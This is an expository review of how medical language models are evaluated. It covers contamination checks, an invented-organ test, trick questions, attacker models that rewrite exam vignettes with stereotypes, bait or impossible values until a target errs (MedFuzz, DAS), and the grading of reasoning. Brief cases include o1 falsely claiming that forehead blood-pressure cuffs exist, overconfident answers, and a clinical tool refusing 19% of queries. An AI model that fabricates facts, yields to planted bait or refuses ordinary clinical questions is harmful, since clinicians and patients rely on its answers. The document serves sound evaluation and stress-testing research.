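Even if memory caused the whole difference, it would add only about two points with options (0.268 × 7.4) and four without to the score of a model that rebuilt 26.8% of the questions. The true figure could be smaller, because questions that are easier to answer are also easier to rebuild. It could also be larger, because a model may recognise a question that it cannot rebuild from the options.

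Two details suggest that the models mostly inferred the questions rather than recalling them. The rebuilt versions that the judge model accepted contained on average only 18.5% of the original's words, compared with 10.9% for those it rejected, so few can have been recited from memory. Accuracy on the rebuilt questions also fell by 25 points when the answer options were removed, though a model that had memorised a question and its answer should have been able to give the answer without them.

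Questions with a wrong answer key could provide a sharper test, because a model that knows the medicine will tend to miss them unless it has memorised the key. All twelve models missed 107 of the study's 3,076 questions, and on 94 of these at least eight models gave the same answer. Claude Opus 5.5 later judged 65 of the 107 keys to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous. No model had reproduced any of these 65 keys, but the team had selected only questions that every model missed, so they can't be used to estimate how often models reproduce a faulty key. To measure that, clinicians would have to identify the faulty keys without seeing the models' answers.

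### Comparing old questions with new ones

Evaluators can avoid most of this checking by using questions written after the model's training ended, such as those from the January 2026 Spanish exams discussed later. Some benchmarks outside medicine, such as LiveBench, regularly replace their questions for this reason.

Models can score lower on newer questions for reasons other than contamination. Nananukul and Kejriwal included 303 questions from MedBullets, a set of exam-style cases posted online since April 2022. Every model scored between 5.5 and 16.2 points lower on these than on MedQA. But all the models came out in July 2024 or later, so they could have seen many of the newer questions too. The models also rebuilt MedBullets questions about as often as the others. MedBullets may be harder, but we cannot tell without a score for doctors.

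A better comparison uses two models, one trained before the new questions appeared and one trained afterwards. If the later model is five points better on the old questions and twelve points better on the new ones, exposure to the new questions in training is a plausible reason for the extra seven. Even then, a new question can closely resemble an old one, because examiners reuse the same diseases and classic presentations.

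### The dispute over a *Nature Medicine* comparison

Another solution is to use private questions, as researchers did in 2026 in response to a reviewer's objection. *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath et al., 2026) compared three general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two products for clinicians. The first version used 1,000 items from MedQA and HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations.

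According to the published peer review file, one reviewer objected that the paper had no decontamination analysis, no unseen questions and no reason to assume that the models had not trained on the benchmarks. The reviewer found this especially problematic because the general models learn from large parts of the web, while the clinical tools look things up in curated medical sources. Another reviewer thought the models had very likely seen the benchmarks and added that such comparisons partly measure how new a model is.

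Vishwanath and colleagues agreed that contamination was a serious threat but did not run a decontamination analysis. Instead, they added 100 queries that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had typed into its internal GPT service during their work. Twelve clinicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them. Newer versions of the general models averaged between 3.52 and 3.62, compared with 3.24 for OpenEvidence and 3.17 for UpToDate. Because the queries had never been public and the general models again scored higher, the team argued that contamination was unlikely to explain the gaps on the public benchmarks. In the revised paper, they acknowledge that models may have seen MedQA or HealthBench in training.

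The reply is good evidence that the general models' lead does not depend on having seen the test. It is weaker evidence about their MedQA scores, because the private queries were rated on clarity and completeness as well as correctness. OpenEvidence did worst on clarity (2.84), and UpToDate refused 19% of the queries. The clinical tools could therefore have trailed on the private queries because of how they communicate, and on MedQA because the general models had seen the questions.

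The clinicians also agreed poorly on individual answers, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.10 to 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement. But most disagreements were by a single point, and all twelve clinicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools. In the second round, the first reviewer said that the clinicians' ratings should be the primary evidence and did not raise contamination again.

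### Inventing an organ

Private questions still ask about real diseases, which a model may know from textbooks. In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) ruled out this knowledge too by inventing an organ, the Glianorex. A physician wrote a short account of its discovery, anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this account into a textbook of about 35,000 words, wrote four-option questions from it (488 in all), and translated everything into French. Two physicians rated the language of 100 English questions as close to that of the US licensing exam.

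The models under test did not get to read the textbooks, so they had no way of knowing the facts. The two physicians hadn't read them either, and each scored 27% on the 100 questions, about what guessing would give. The fourteen models in the main comparison averaged 63.8%. These are some of their scores, in per cent:

| Model | English, written by GPT-4 Turbo | English, written by Claude | French, written by GPT-4 Turbo | French, written by Claude |
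|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74 | 72 | 69 | 71 |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 72 | 73 | 67 | 67 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 65 | 69 | 68 | 68 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 67 | 65 | 69 |
| Internist.ai 7B | 64 | 61 | 61 | 59 |
| Meerkat 7B | 66 | 57 | 49 | 50 |
| Mistral 7B | 59 | 54 | 56 | 50 |

One of the sample questions shows how a careful reader could choose correctly without knowing what a Glianorex does. A man who works night shifts has mood swings and tremors. He drinks, rarely exercises and eats food low in micronutrients. The correct option recommends a blood test, a supplement, an exercise plan, giving up alcohol, stress management and a strategy for his body clock. Nearly every item addresses a detail in the case, while the closest wrong option addresses only his diet and drinking.

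Some of that is sensible medicine, since a doctor would tell this man to stop drinking no matter which organ was at fault. To find out how well a model could score from the options alone, Griot and colleagues hid the questions from another model, DeepSeek-V3. Its average score fell from 70.1% to 46.5%, so it kept nearly half of its advantage over chance. Asking for a chain of thought changed neither score by more than a point.

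The model's written reasoning mixed made-up facts, rules borrowed from real diseases, and exam technique. In one case it argued that highly specific answers "are often correct when other choices are generic". But it did not tend to pick longer options, so length cannot have been the main cue.

### Cues left by the question writer

The high scores may also reflect how models write questions. A model that writes a question from a textbook page takes the correct answer from the page and must make up three wrong ones. It may give the correct answer more details that fit the case, as with the night-shift worker. Or it may produce the wrong answers by changing parts of the correct one, which makes the option most like the others a good guess, as it may have been in the NEJM image questions. In one of the French sample questions, two options name the same diagnostic test and the same type of treatment,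 while the other two differ on both. The correct answer is one of the matching pair, so anyone who notices the match has a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

GPT-4 Turbo scored no better on its own questions than on Claude's, so it was not simply recognising its own style. This doesn't rule out help from writing habits the two models share. Griot and colleagues accept that some bias may remain, but think it unlikely to explain the whole gap because the physicians scored so low. This argument assumes that physicians would have noticed and used the same cues. But the physicians said the invented terms had left them guessing, so their 27% score may reflect their strategy more than what a determined exam candidate could have achieved.

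The paper also claims that medical training helped models in English but not in French. Meerkat and Internist.ai were both built from Mistral 7B. The paper's table supports the claim for Meerkat, whose medical training used only multiple-choice questions, but Internist.ai beat Mistral 7B in both languages.

The experiment shows that a model can pass a medical-looking exam without any of the relevant facts. It cannot show how much of a MedQA score comes from the same skill, because people wrote the MedQA questions and probably left different cues. Models that did well on MedQA also tended to do well on the Glianorex (R² = 0.60), but we would expect that if some models are better at reading than others.

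The test would be more informative if people wrote the questions and revised them until models scored about 25% when shown only the answer options. The evaluator could then test the model with and without the relevant textbook page. Scoring well only with the page would show that the model can reason with unfamiliar facts, as a doctor must when a new disease appears.

### Making the familiar answer wrong

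Psychologists have long known that experience can get in the way of solving a problem. In 1942, Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people had to measure out water with three jars. In one problem the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solution is to fill the second jar and pour off the first jar once and the third jar twice:

127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100.

After several problems of this kind, people got jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. The old method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but many people missed the simpler solution, 23 − 3. This fixation on a familiar method is called the *Einstellung* effect (German for "mental set" or "attitude").

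Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, built a medical test around it, the Medical Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (mARC). They wrote 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US licensing exam, using at least one of three devices in each:

- A strong cue points to a familiar answer, but another fact makes that answer impossible.
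- The usual test or treatment is tempting, but the case does not contain enough information to justify it. The correct answer is to find out more.
- A measurement lies near the level at which doctors normally act, but the context shows that the usual threshold does not apply to this patient.

Fifty-three of the questions include an option to seek more information. The team kept only questions that at least two of three physicians considered reasonable for a medical graduate, so that they tested flexibility rather than rare knowledge.

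The worked example concerns a patient who takes an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents clots, and has become less alert. Anticoagulants can cause bleeding in the brain, so the reflex is to order a CT scan of the head. But this patient was born without a brain. Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, a follow-up by largely the same team, set out the logic formally:

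- Background knowledge: brain bleed → brain present; anencephaly → no brain present.
- Habit: anticoagulant ⇒ suspect a brain bleed.
- Case: anticoagulant and anencephaly.
- Conclusion: no brain present, therefore no brain bleed.

The habit is only a default, so the strict rules override it. The correct answer is to get more clinical information, such as how long the patient has been like this. GPT-4o answered incorrectly, on the grounds that an abnormal EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, might indicate a bleed.

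In another question, a blood pressure reading comes from an amputated limb. OpenAI's o1 chose to repeat the measurement on the forehead and falsely claimed that special cuffs exist for this purpose.

### Scores and confidence

Five medical graduates working in internal medicine, paediatrics or neurology took the test online and averaged 66%. The best models available in December 2024 did significantly worse. DeepSeek-R1 scored 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50%, and o1 48%. Medalpaca and two versions of Meditron, all specialised medical models, scored close to zero because their answers went off topic.

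Kim and colleagues also examined how confident the models were. They did not ask for a rating. Instead, they put each question to each model 15 times, changing the patient's age by up to ten days, and took the level of agreement among the answers as the model's confidence. They then calculated the Brier score, which is the average squared distance between confidence and correctness:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (confidence − outcome)²,

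where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets 1 on that question, the worst possible result. Even the best models were overconfident, and smaller ones were worse.

The method may exaggerate this because, where possible, the team set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of their answers, to zero. Without randomness, a model will nearly always give the same answer when the patient's age changes by only a few days, even if the decision was close. The results still show that repeating a question at this setting is a poor way for a user to judge whether to trust the answer.

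Newer models have caught up with the physicians. In January 2026, Shidara and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.1 scored 75.1%. Its score and those of GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4-Fast did not differ significantly from the physicians' 66%. The newer reasoning models' confidence also matched their accuracy better. GPT-5.1 got the amputated-limb question right by ignoring the reading and basing treatment on the patient's condition.

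The physicians' average comes from five people (95% confidence interval 55% to 75%), so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that models and physicians are equally good. The physicians also had two hours for 100 questions, or 72 seconds each, while the reasoning models ran at their highest effort setting. The questions are now online, so any later model may have trained on them. Evaluators will need to run the contamination checks described above before interpreting such a model's score.

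Both papers also look at the 20 questions most of the physicians got wrong. DeepSeek-R1 was reliably right on nine of these and reliably wrong on eight, while Claude Opus 4.1 was reliably right on eleven and reliably wrong on five. Shidara and colleagues conclude that strong models may be less prone to fixation than people. But they chose these questions because physicians had failed them, so almost any competent test-taker would look good by comparison. Physicians would probably look just as good on the 20 questions the models found hardest.

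Kim and colleagues used the same 20 questions to check for faulty answer keys. They argue that flawed questions would make both physicians and models waver, whereas DeepSeek-R1 was usually consistent. That reasoning works for ambiguous questions, but if a key were plainly wrong, physicians and models would agree on the better answer and all be marked wrong. The eight questions that both missed are therefore the most suspicious. The team inspected them by hand and found no systematic flaw, but a review by outside physicians would be more convincing.

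### Larger sets and altered dilemmas

A hundred handwritten questions is a small test. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, used language models to produce 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. Each pair has an original and a "trap" version, in which a few decisive findings now point to a competing disease. Their main measure is the share of correctly diagnosed originals for which the model gives the same diagnosis to the trap:

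bias trap rate = P(old diagnosis on the trap | correct on the original).

This measure is stricter than the flip rate in one respect, because it counts only errors where the model gives the old answer. Four physicians checked 1,500 pairs and accepted 96.1%. Chen and colleagues report that frontier models did well on the originals but often gave the wrong answers the traps were designed to elicit.

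It is less clear that familiarity caused the errors. The team chose starting cases in which the two diagnoses were almost equally probable, with a gap of less than half a percentage point. The old diagnosis was therefore not obviously the more familiar one, and a model might have stuck to it because it overlooked the new findings. In the mARC example, by contrast, the model has to override a well-known association.

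The association is even stronger when the original is famous. In July 2025, researchers at Mount Sinai, including Girish Nadkarni, who also worked on the ChatGPT Health study, published a test based on altered puzzles and ethics cases in *npj Digital Medicine*. One was the old riddle about a surgeon who cannot operate on an injured boy because "he's my son", to which the answer is that the surgeon is his mother. The researchers changed the text to state that the surgeon was the boy's father, but some models still answered that the surgeon was his mother. In the original version of another case, parents refuse a blood transfusion for their child on religious grounds. When the researchers wrote that the parents had already agreed, some models still discussed whether to overrule their refusal.

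Contamination is useful here because the original answer is so well known that a model which repeats it has almost certainly relied on the old version. But the method only works with famous cases, and a model that fails on a riddle that appeared thousands of times in its training data might still read an ordinary patient's notes carefully. People who know the riddle may make the same mistake if they read quickly.

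### Whether trick questions are fair

Kim and colleagues accept that mARC's questions are unlikely to come up in practice, which is an obvious objection to it. Infants with anencephaly usually die within hours or days, so a doctor who read that a patient on anticoagulants had no brain would suspect a mistake in the notes and might order a scan to check. They say they aim to find out how models fail, not to predict how well models would do on a ward.

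The failure rate on such a test therefore says little about the failure rate in a clinic. If *p* is the share of patients for whom the usual answer is wrong, the overall error rate is

p × (error rate on trick cases) + (1 − p) × (error rate on ordinary cases).

Suppose one patient in 200 is a trick case. A model that fails half of these cases makes 0.25 more errors per 100 patients than a model that fails none. That might still matter a great deal if the errors are dangerous, but it is a much smaller difference than a score of 50% on the trick cases suggests.

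The physicians' scores weaken the objection. If the questions had been unfair to everyone, physicians should have done as badly as the models of 2024, but they did better. Claude Opus 4.1's score of 75% also shows that careful reasoning can solve most of the questions. But physicians wrote the questions and other physicians approved them, so the set may favour the way physicians think. Testing drafts on a model and keeping only those it fails would bias the comparison further against models, as would using the automatically generated hard cases in the next section.

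A trick question can be realistic. Suppose the woman in the thyroid case had her whole thyroid removed five years ago, and the vignette no longer mentions an enlarged gland. Everything else still suggests postpartum thyroiditis, including the recent birth, the high hormone level and the scan with almost no uptake. But she has no thyroid to become inflamed, so the most likely explanation is that her dose of replacement hormone is too high. Doctors see patients like this, so a set of such cases would be a better guide to how a model behaves in practice than a set of absurd ones.

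## Letting an attacker model search for failures

Physicians take a long time to write trick questions by hand, and every model gets the same ones. An evaluator can instead have a second language model, the attacker, rewrite exam questions until the model under test, the target, gets them wrong. *MedFuzz* (Ness, Matton and colleagues, 2024), a project led from Microsoft Research, applies this idea to medical questions. The name comes from fuzzing, in which software engineers feed a program unexpected input to find what breaks it.

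### How MedFuzz works

1. The target reads the original question, writes a short chain of thought, rates its confidence in each option from 1 to 5 and chooses one. The attack goes ahead only if it chooses correctly.
2. The attacker reads the question, the correct answer, and the target's reasoning and ratings. It plans an edit and rewrites the vignette, with instructions not to change the correct answer.
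3. The target answers the edited question in a new session. It knows nothing about the attacker or the earlier version.
4. If the target is still right, the attacker reads the new reasoning and ratings, writes an analysis of why it failed, and tries again. It stops when the target gets the question wrong or after five attempts.

The attacker uses the ratings to judge whether its edits are moving the target closer to a wrong answer. If the target's confidence in the right option drops from 5 to 3, the last edit helped.

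The guidelines for the US licensing exam allow a patient's background to make a wrong option tempting if it provides real medical evidence, but not if it relies on a stereotype. Candidates never have to resist such stereotypes, but an AI system may have to when a doctor types in a patient's whole background. Every edit therefore broke this rule, as the attacker could add only personal details, such as income, habits or country of origin, that favoured a wrong option through a misconception.

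In one example, a six-year-old boy has jaundice, anaemia and severe bone pain, and his blood smear shows clumps of elongated, curved cells. GPT-3.5 correctly chose sickle cell disease. The attacker model then added that the family was poor and fond of herbal remedies, and that the boy had been to hospital before for minor ailments. It also added that his parents came from a region where haemoglobin C, a different inherited variant, is more common, and that a sibling had alpha-thalassaemia, an inherited anaemia. GPT-3.5 changed its answer to haemoglobin C.

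The herbal remedies fit the attacker's instructions, but the parents' origin and the sibling's illness are real evidence about inherited blood disorders. Ness and colleagues acknowledge that these details make the wrong options more likely. The answer key is still correct because the curved cells indicate sickle cell disease. However, the mistake may have little to do with stereotypes.

The researchers tested seven models on 1,181 MedQA questions, always using GPT-4 as the attacker. After five attempts per question, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored about as well as the average human candidate (76.6%). The humans took the ordinary exam, though, so we don't know how they would have scored on the edited questions.

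### Checking that a success was not luck

A target model can also change its answer because it was uncertain to begin with. In another example from the paper, a homeless man is coughing up blood and has failing kidneys. When the attacker added that he was Native American and had a history of substance abuse, GPT-3.5's chosen treatment no longer included plasmapheresis, which filters harmful antibodies out of the blood. But its reasoning hardly changed. Both times it diagnosed the same immune disease and wrote that plasmapheresis could also be considered, so it may have been about equally likely to give either answer.

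Ness and colleagues therefore test individual successes against control edits. The attacker model replaces the added text with other personal details, keeping the sentence structure and number of words. In the sickle cell case, for example, the parents became "researchers in a region where malaria is more prevalent". The test then compares how far each edit moves the target's probability of choosing the right answer:

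d = |P(right on the edited question) − P(right on the original)|.

The p-value is the share of control edits whose *d* is at least as large as the attack's. If 3 of 30 control edits move the target at least as much as the attack did, the p-value is 0.10.

The medical co-authors picked four successful attacks for this test from the ten that GPT-4 had ranked highest. None of the 30 controls matched the sickle cell attack, which gives a p-value below 1/30, or 0.033. The next lowest p-value was 0.10, and the other two were 0.16 or more. Testing four cases also makes it more likely that at least one gets a low p-value by chance. The usual correction would require a p-value of 0.05 ÷ 4 = 0.0125, which takes about 80 controls to reach.

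A low p-value shows only that the content of the edit mattered more than its length or form, not whether the model relied on a stereotype or on evidence. The control in the sickle cell case removed the hint about haemoglobin C, so a model responding sensibly to that hint would also produce a low p-value. The new wording may also have helped the target, because the sickle cell gene is common where malaria is.

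### The 94% failure rate

*Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, *Nature Health*, July 2026) describes a much larger search, using a framework called DAS (Dynamic, Automatic and Systematic). It reports that 15 models had a median MedQA accuracy above 80%, but 94% of previously correct answers failed when an attacker edited the questions. The team's 2025 preprint, *Beyond Benchmarks*, gives the details and includes a sixteenth model, o3-mini, in this part of the study.

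For each model, the team took 100 questions that it had answered correctly. An attacker built on OpenAI's o3 then had up to five rounds to produce a wrong answer. It could read the model's earlier replies and combine edits, but only from a fixed set of six:

| Edit | What it does | New right answer? | Valid, according to the team | Realism, according to the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer negation | Replaces the correct option with "None of the options are correct" | Yes | About 100% | Low |
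| Question inversion | Asks which options are *not* right | Yes | 96% | Low |
| Choice expansion | Adds plausible wrong options, for a total of eight or nine | No | 86% | Low |
| Narrative distraction | Inserts irrelevant remarks | No | About 100% | Medium |
| Cognitive bait | Adds remarks in favour of a wrong option, such as that most colleagues would choose it | No | No figure for MedQA | High |
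| Physiological impossibility | Changes a number to an impossible one and adds an option saying that the text contains false information | Yes | 97% | High |

Two board-certified physicians reviewed 100 questions for each of the three edits that have an exact percentage. The team treated answer negation and narrative distraction as valid because of how those edits work. Answer negation's validity is doubtful, since the clinician who checked the same kind of edit for Bedi and colleagues confirmed only 68 of 100.

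Question inversion worked best, with an average failure rate of 60% when used alone. Pan and colleagues believe this exposes surface-level pattern matching. The scoring could also explain the result, because the model must now list every wrong option and gets no credit for an incomplete list. If its errors were independent, a model that judged each of four wrong options correctly 90% of the time would produce the full list only 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

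In one of the paper's examples, a man catches gonorrhoea twice, and the original question asks why he did not become immune. Claude Sonnet 4 answered correctly through four rounds of edits. In the fifth, the attacker added a cousin's puppy that needed vaccinations and changed the question to ask which explanations were *not* the best. Claude named three of the four wrong options but left out "Lack of necessary vaccination", which counted as a failure. The mention of the puppy may have contributed to the error, but so may the need to list every wrong option.

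The paper is less clear about cognitive bait, which is described as highly effective on MedQA in the results section, while attacks of this kind are described as ineffective there in the discussion. Physiological impossibility also worked well. For the man with kidney failure and mottled feet after a heart procedure, the attacker raised his creatinine, a measure of kidney function, from 4.2 to 420 mg/dL, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the option about false information. A doctor might well assume a typing error and diagnose him anyway, but the question had instructed the model to choose that option if any information was impossible.

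A seventh change, applied to every question, replaced the instruction that only one option was correct with one saying that more than one could be. This alone lowered the median score from 86% to 80%, and the scores of Llama 4 Scout, MedGemma and Gemma 3 by over 35%. If the 100 questions came from the run with the original instruction, as the paper's description suggests, these three models would have failed many of them before the attacker did anything.

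### One attempt and many attempts

Failure rates like 94% depend heavily on how often the attacker may try. If each attempt fools the model with probability *q*, and the attempts are independent, the model withstands all *k* of them with probability (1 − q)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 25 attempts |
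|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 10% | 18% | 40% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% | 93% |
| 30% | 30% | 83% | 97% | over 99.9% |

If the attacker gets 25 attempts at each question, a model that is right nine times out of ten will appear to fail on almost every question. Similarly, a doctor who misread 10% of the edited cases would "fail" on 41% of the questions in a five-round test. Neither MedFuzz nor DAS tested doctors this way.

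We can work the formula backwards to roughly estimate the failure rate in a single round. A failure rate of 94% after five rounds corresponds to about 43% per round. The most resistant model, o4-mini, failed on 69% of its questions, or about 21% per round. These rates are still high, so repeated attempts alone don't explain the failures. But they are fairer than the five-round rates to compare with results from a test that edits each case once.

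Real attempts are not independent. An attacker that learns from its failures may do better in later rounds, while differences between questions can make failures accumulate more slowly. Suppose a model always fails on 10% of the questions when someone edits them and never fails on the rest. Its failure rate is 10% after one attempt and still 10% after 25. A model with an independent 10% risk on every attempt would also start at 10%, but would reach 93% after 25. An evaluator should therefore report the failure rate after each round, since the first round alone can't distinguish these models.

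In *MedFuzz*, accuracy fell by less with each further attempt to fool the model, which Ness and colleagues take as a sign that it was settling at a new level. But the losses would also shrink if every attempt fooled the model on 10% of the questions it still answered correctly. In that case, 100 correct answers would become 90, then 81, then about 73, and accuracy would keep falling towards zero. A better check is to divide the new failures on each attempt by the number of questions the model was still answering correctly before it. If that share falls towards zero, the remaining answers would probably survive further attempts.

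The failure rate also depends on the attacker's budget. Pan and colleagues put the cost of attacking 100 questions at $8 to $12, so anyone who wants a higher failure rate can afford more rounds. They ran the whole test three times on three models, and o3's failure rate varied by only a few points around 77%. The result is therefore repeatable, but it still comes from a deliberate search for failures.

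The search measures the worst case, meaning the share of questions for which the attacker can find some version that defeats the model. A patient brings only one version, and no one has chosen it to mislead the model. MCML's *Gaps in the Benchmark* (2026), an article from the Munich research centre to which several of the authors belong, obscures this difference when it calls the models "easily confused by the slightest conversational detour". The 94% came from up to five rounds, and the team itself rates the most effective edit as unrealistic.

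The worst case is still worth knowing. If a product has a million users, some will happen to word a question in a way that makes the system fail, and a search can find those wordings before patients use them. But predicting how many patients will get a wrong answer also requires an estimate of how often such wordings occur.

Pan and colleagues ran a second test that avoids the problem of repeated attempts. They took 192 open-ended cases from HealthBench, in which physicians had listed what a good answer should include or avoid. For each case, the attacker picked one criterion the model had met and rewrote the prompt once, using only distraction, bait or an impossible value. The six best models then violated that criterion in 76% of cases on average. Physicians accepted between 92% and 97% of the edits, depending on the type. This is stronger evidence of fragility than the 94%. However, the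 attacker could still choose which of the met criteria to target, and a model can meet one criterion without getting the case right.

### Hard cases without a search

An evaluator who wants an average can generate difficult cases without letting the generator react to the target. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Inflated Excellence or True Performance?*, do this with a system called DyReMe. It starts from cases in three diagnostic datasets, mostly in Chinese, and GPT-4.1 rewrites them:

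- It looks up a disease that resembles the correct diagnosis.
- It uses that disease to build one of four traps, chosen at random: the patient's own mistaken diagnosis, a distracting medical history, outside noise or misplaced symptoms.
- It rephrases the case in the style of an invented person. Only the way of speaking carries over, because a miner's occupation, for instance, would itself suggest a lung disease.
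- A validator checks the logic, the symptoms, the difficulty and the trap, and sends the case back for revision until it passes.

In one case, a patient with iron deficiency anaemia says she has sideroblastic anaemia, a rarer disorder in which the body cannot use its iron properly. GPT-4o made the right diagnosis, while WiNGPT2-9B, a small medical model, agreed with the patient.

Scores fell much less than in DAS. GPT-5 went from 73.8% on the original datasets to 67.7%, and each of the eleven models lost about five to ten points. These scores average how often the right diagnosis came first, in the top three and in the top five. Since people do come to doctors with their own theories, this is probably closer to what would happen in a clinic, but the proportions are artificial because every case contains a trap and the validator rejects those it rates as too easy.

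Something other than the traps may also explain some of the fall. Zhang and colleagues report that their method nearly quadrupled the number of different diagnoses in one dataset and doubled it in the others. If the models had to find these new diagnoses, the diseases themselves may have made the new cases harder. Three experts rated the generated questions almost as highly as the originals for sense and clinical relevance (3.89 against 3.97 out of 5). These ratings are reassuring about the questions' quality but don't establish that the listed diagnosis was still the best one in each case.

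### Edits that make the answer key wrong

An attacker succeeds when the target's answer no longer matches the key, and often the easiest way to cause that is to change the clinical facts so that the key may no longer be right. Suppose an attacker working on the thyroid question first gives the woman a stressful job, then a nervous temperament, and the target still answers postpartum thyroiditis. The attacker then adds the kelp tablets that, as explained earlier, make Graves' disease possible again. The target switches to Graves' disease and the attacker reports a success, even though the target may have interpreted the case more accurately than the attacker did.

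MedFuzz is especially prone to this drift because its attacker builds on its earlier edits. The DAS attacker returns to the original question in every round, so edits don't accumulate across rounds. It can still combine two or more edits in one round, and each may be faulty. Repeated attempts also raise the risk of a spoiled answer key, just as they raise the failure rate. If 5% of edits spoil the answer key, the chance of at least one spoiled version in five rounds is 23%.

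Faulty edits are also overrepresented among the attacker's successes. The physicians in the DAS study rejected 14 of 100 questions with added options. Suppose a model gets a fifth of the 86 sound questions wrong, about 17, and is marked wrong on all 14 faulty ones because it gives the better answer. Then 14 of its 31 recorded failures, or 45%, are the evaluator's errors.

An evaluator should therefore draw the sample for review from the successful attacks rather than from all edits. The sample should be random and include every kind of edit and every round, since late successes are the most likely to combine several changes. In *MedFuzz*, doctors reviewed the ten successes that GPT-4 had ranked highest, so their review is weak evidence about the rest. As with single edits, the reviewers should answer the edited question without seeing the answer key or the target's choice.

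The evaluator can then correct the failure rate. Suppose an attacker succeeds on 940 of 1,000 questions, and clinicians find that 14 of 100 sampled successes have a wrong answer key. About 132 of the 940 successes are then probably invalid, which leaves 808 genuine failures, or 81%. With a sample of 100, the share of invalid successes could plausibly be between 8% and 22%, so the corrected rate is between about 73% and 86%. The evaluator should rerun the attack on the 132 questions with invalid successes or leave them out, rather than count them as passes, because the attack stopped before the model had faced a valid edit that might have made it fail.

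## Grading the reasoning as well as the answer

The tests so far judge a model by its answers. A model that gets the right answer for a bad reason passes them until someone happens to find the edit that exposes it. An evaluator can look for the bad reason more directly by grading the chain of thought or explanation that comes with the answer. (Whether that text is what led the model to its answer is a separate problem, which the next section covers.)

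The usual procedure has four steps:

1. A clinician writes out the reasoning that leads to the answer, or a rubric, which is a list of things that a good response should contain.
2. The evaluator splits this into steps that a grader can mark as present or absent.
3. A grader, either a clinician or a judge model, looks for each step in the model's text.
4. Clinicians grade a sample of the same texts to check the grader.

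An expert might write three steps for the thyroid case. The symptoms and blood tests show too much thyroid hormone. The gland takes up almost no iodine, so it isn't making the extra hormone and must be leaking what it had stored. A painless leak four months after a birth is most likely postpartum thyroiditis.

Suppose a model writes that the woman has too much thyroid hormone, that the scan shows low uptake because her overactive gland is already full of iodine, and that thyroiditis is common after childbirth, so the answer is B. B is correct, but the model has misread the scan, so its reasoning scores two out of three. The mistake could harm her during treatment, because someone who believes the gland is overactive may prescribe a drug that stops it making hormone, which doesn't help when the gland is leaking hormone.

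Evaluators can only find right answers with wrong reasons if they check the reasoning behind right answers too. In *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 100 MedQA questions and concentrated their analysis on the seven it got wrong. This helped them find specific mistakes. For example, the model recognised that a patient's leg had lost its blood supply and chose surgery to remove the clot, but skipped the heparin that should come first. Any right answers with wrong reasons, however, would be among the 93 questions the model got right.

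### MedThink-Bench

*Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedThink-Bench, a benchmark for this kind of grading. The benchmark has 500 difficult questions in ten fields, from pharmacology to ethics, drawn from ten public datasets, including MedQA. Two physicians wrote out the reasoning for each question step by step, and a third settled their disagreements.

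The judge model, GPT-4o-mini, receives the question, the tested model's whole explanation and one expert step at a time. It decides whether the explanation supports that step. The score for a question is

expert steps that the explanation supports ÷ all expert steps,

and the model's overall score is the average over the 500 questions.

To check the judge, medical experts graded the explanations of all twelve models. The team also ran GPT-4o-mini without the expert steps, so it had to estimate how many steps a question needed and how many the explanation contained.

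| Grader | Lowest and highest model score | Correlation with experts | Agreement with experts' ranking (Kendall's tau) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.453 to 0.759 | – | – |
| Judge with expert steps | 0.482 to 0.769 | 0.68 to 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Judge without expert steps | 0.823 to 0.907 | 0.01 to 0.27 | 0.06 |

Twelve models make 66 pairs. A tau of 0.88 means that the judge and the experts put about 62 of those pairs in the same order, while a tau of 0.06 means about 35, barely more than chance. Without the expert steps, GPT-4o-mini gave a score of 0.823 even to Med42-70B, the model that the experts rated worst. So a judge model's rating of an explanation may reveal very little about its quality if the judge has no expert steps to compare it with.

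With the steps, the judge was good but not perfect. Experts agreed with about 85% of the steps it credited, and it credited about 84% of the steps they did. The judge took 52 minutes and cost 80 cents, while the experts took almost 62 hours. The size of the judge also mattered. Seven larger models scored Llama 3.3 70B's explanations between 0.522 and 0.553, but three small Llama models scored the same explanations between 0.704 and 0.891.

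The check is not fully independent, because the same ten people helped write the expert steps and grade the models, according to the preprint by Zhou and colleagues. The preprint describes the experts' task in one place as counting the steps they themselves thought necessary, and in another as checking whether each written step was present. If they checked for the written steps, the high agreement shows that GPT-4o-mini can detect whether a text contains a given step, but not that the steps are a good measure of reasoning.

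### Sound reasoning or resemblance to the expert

MedGemma-27B had the best reasoning score of the twelve models, well ahead of much larger ones, though it answered only 38.4% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 had the best accuracy, at 69.2%, but a lower reasoning score than MedGemma. Zhou and colleagues explain that a model can reach a wrong answer through partly valid reasoning or a right answer through flawed reasoning, and they consider the reasoning score the more faithful measure.

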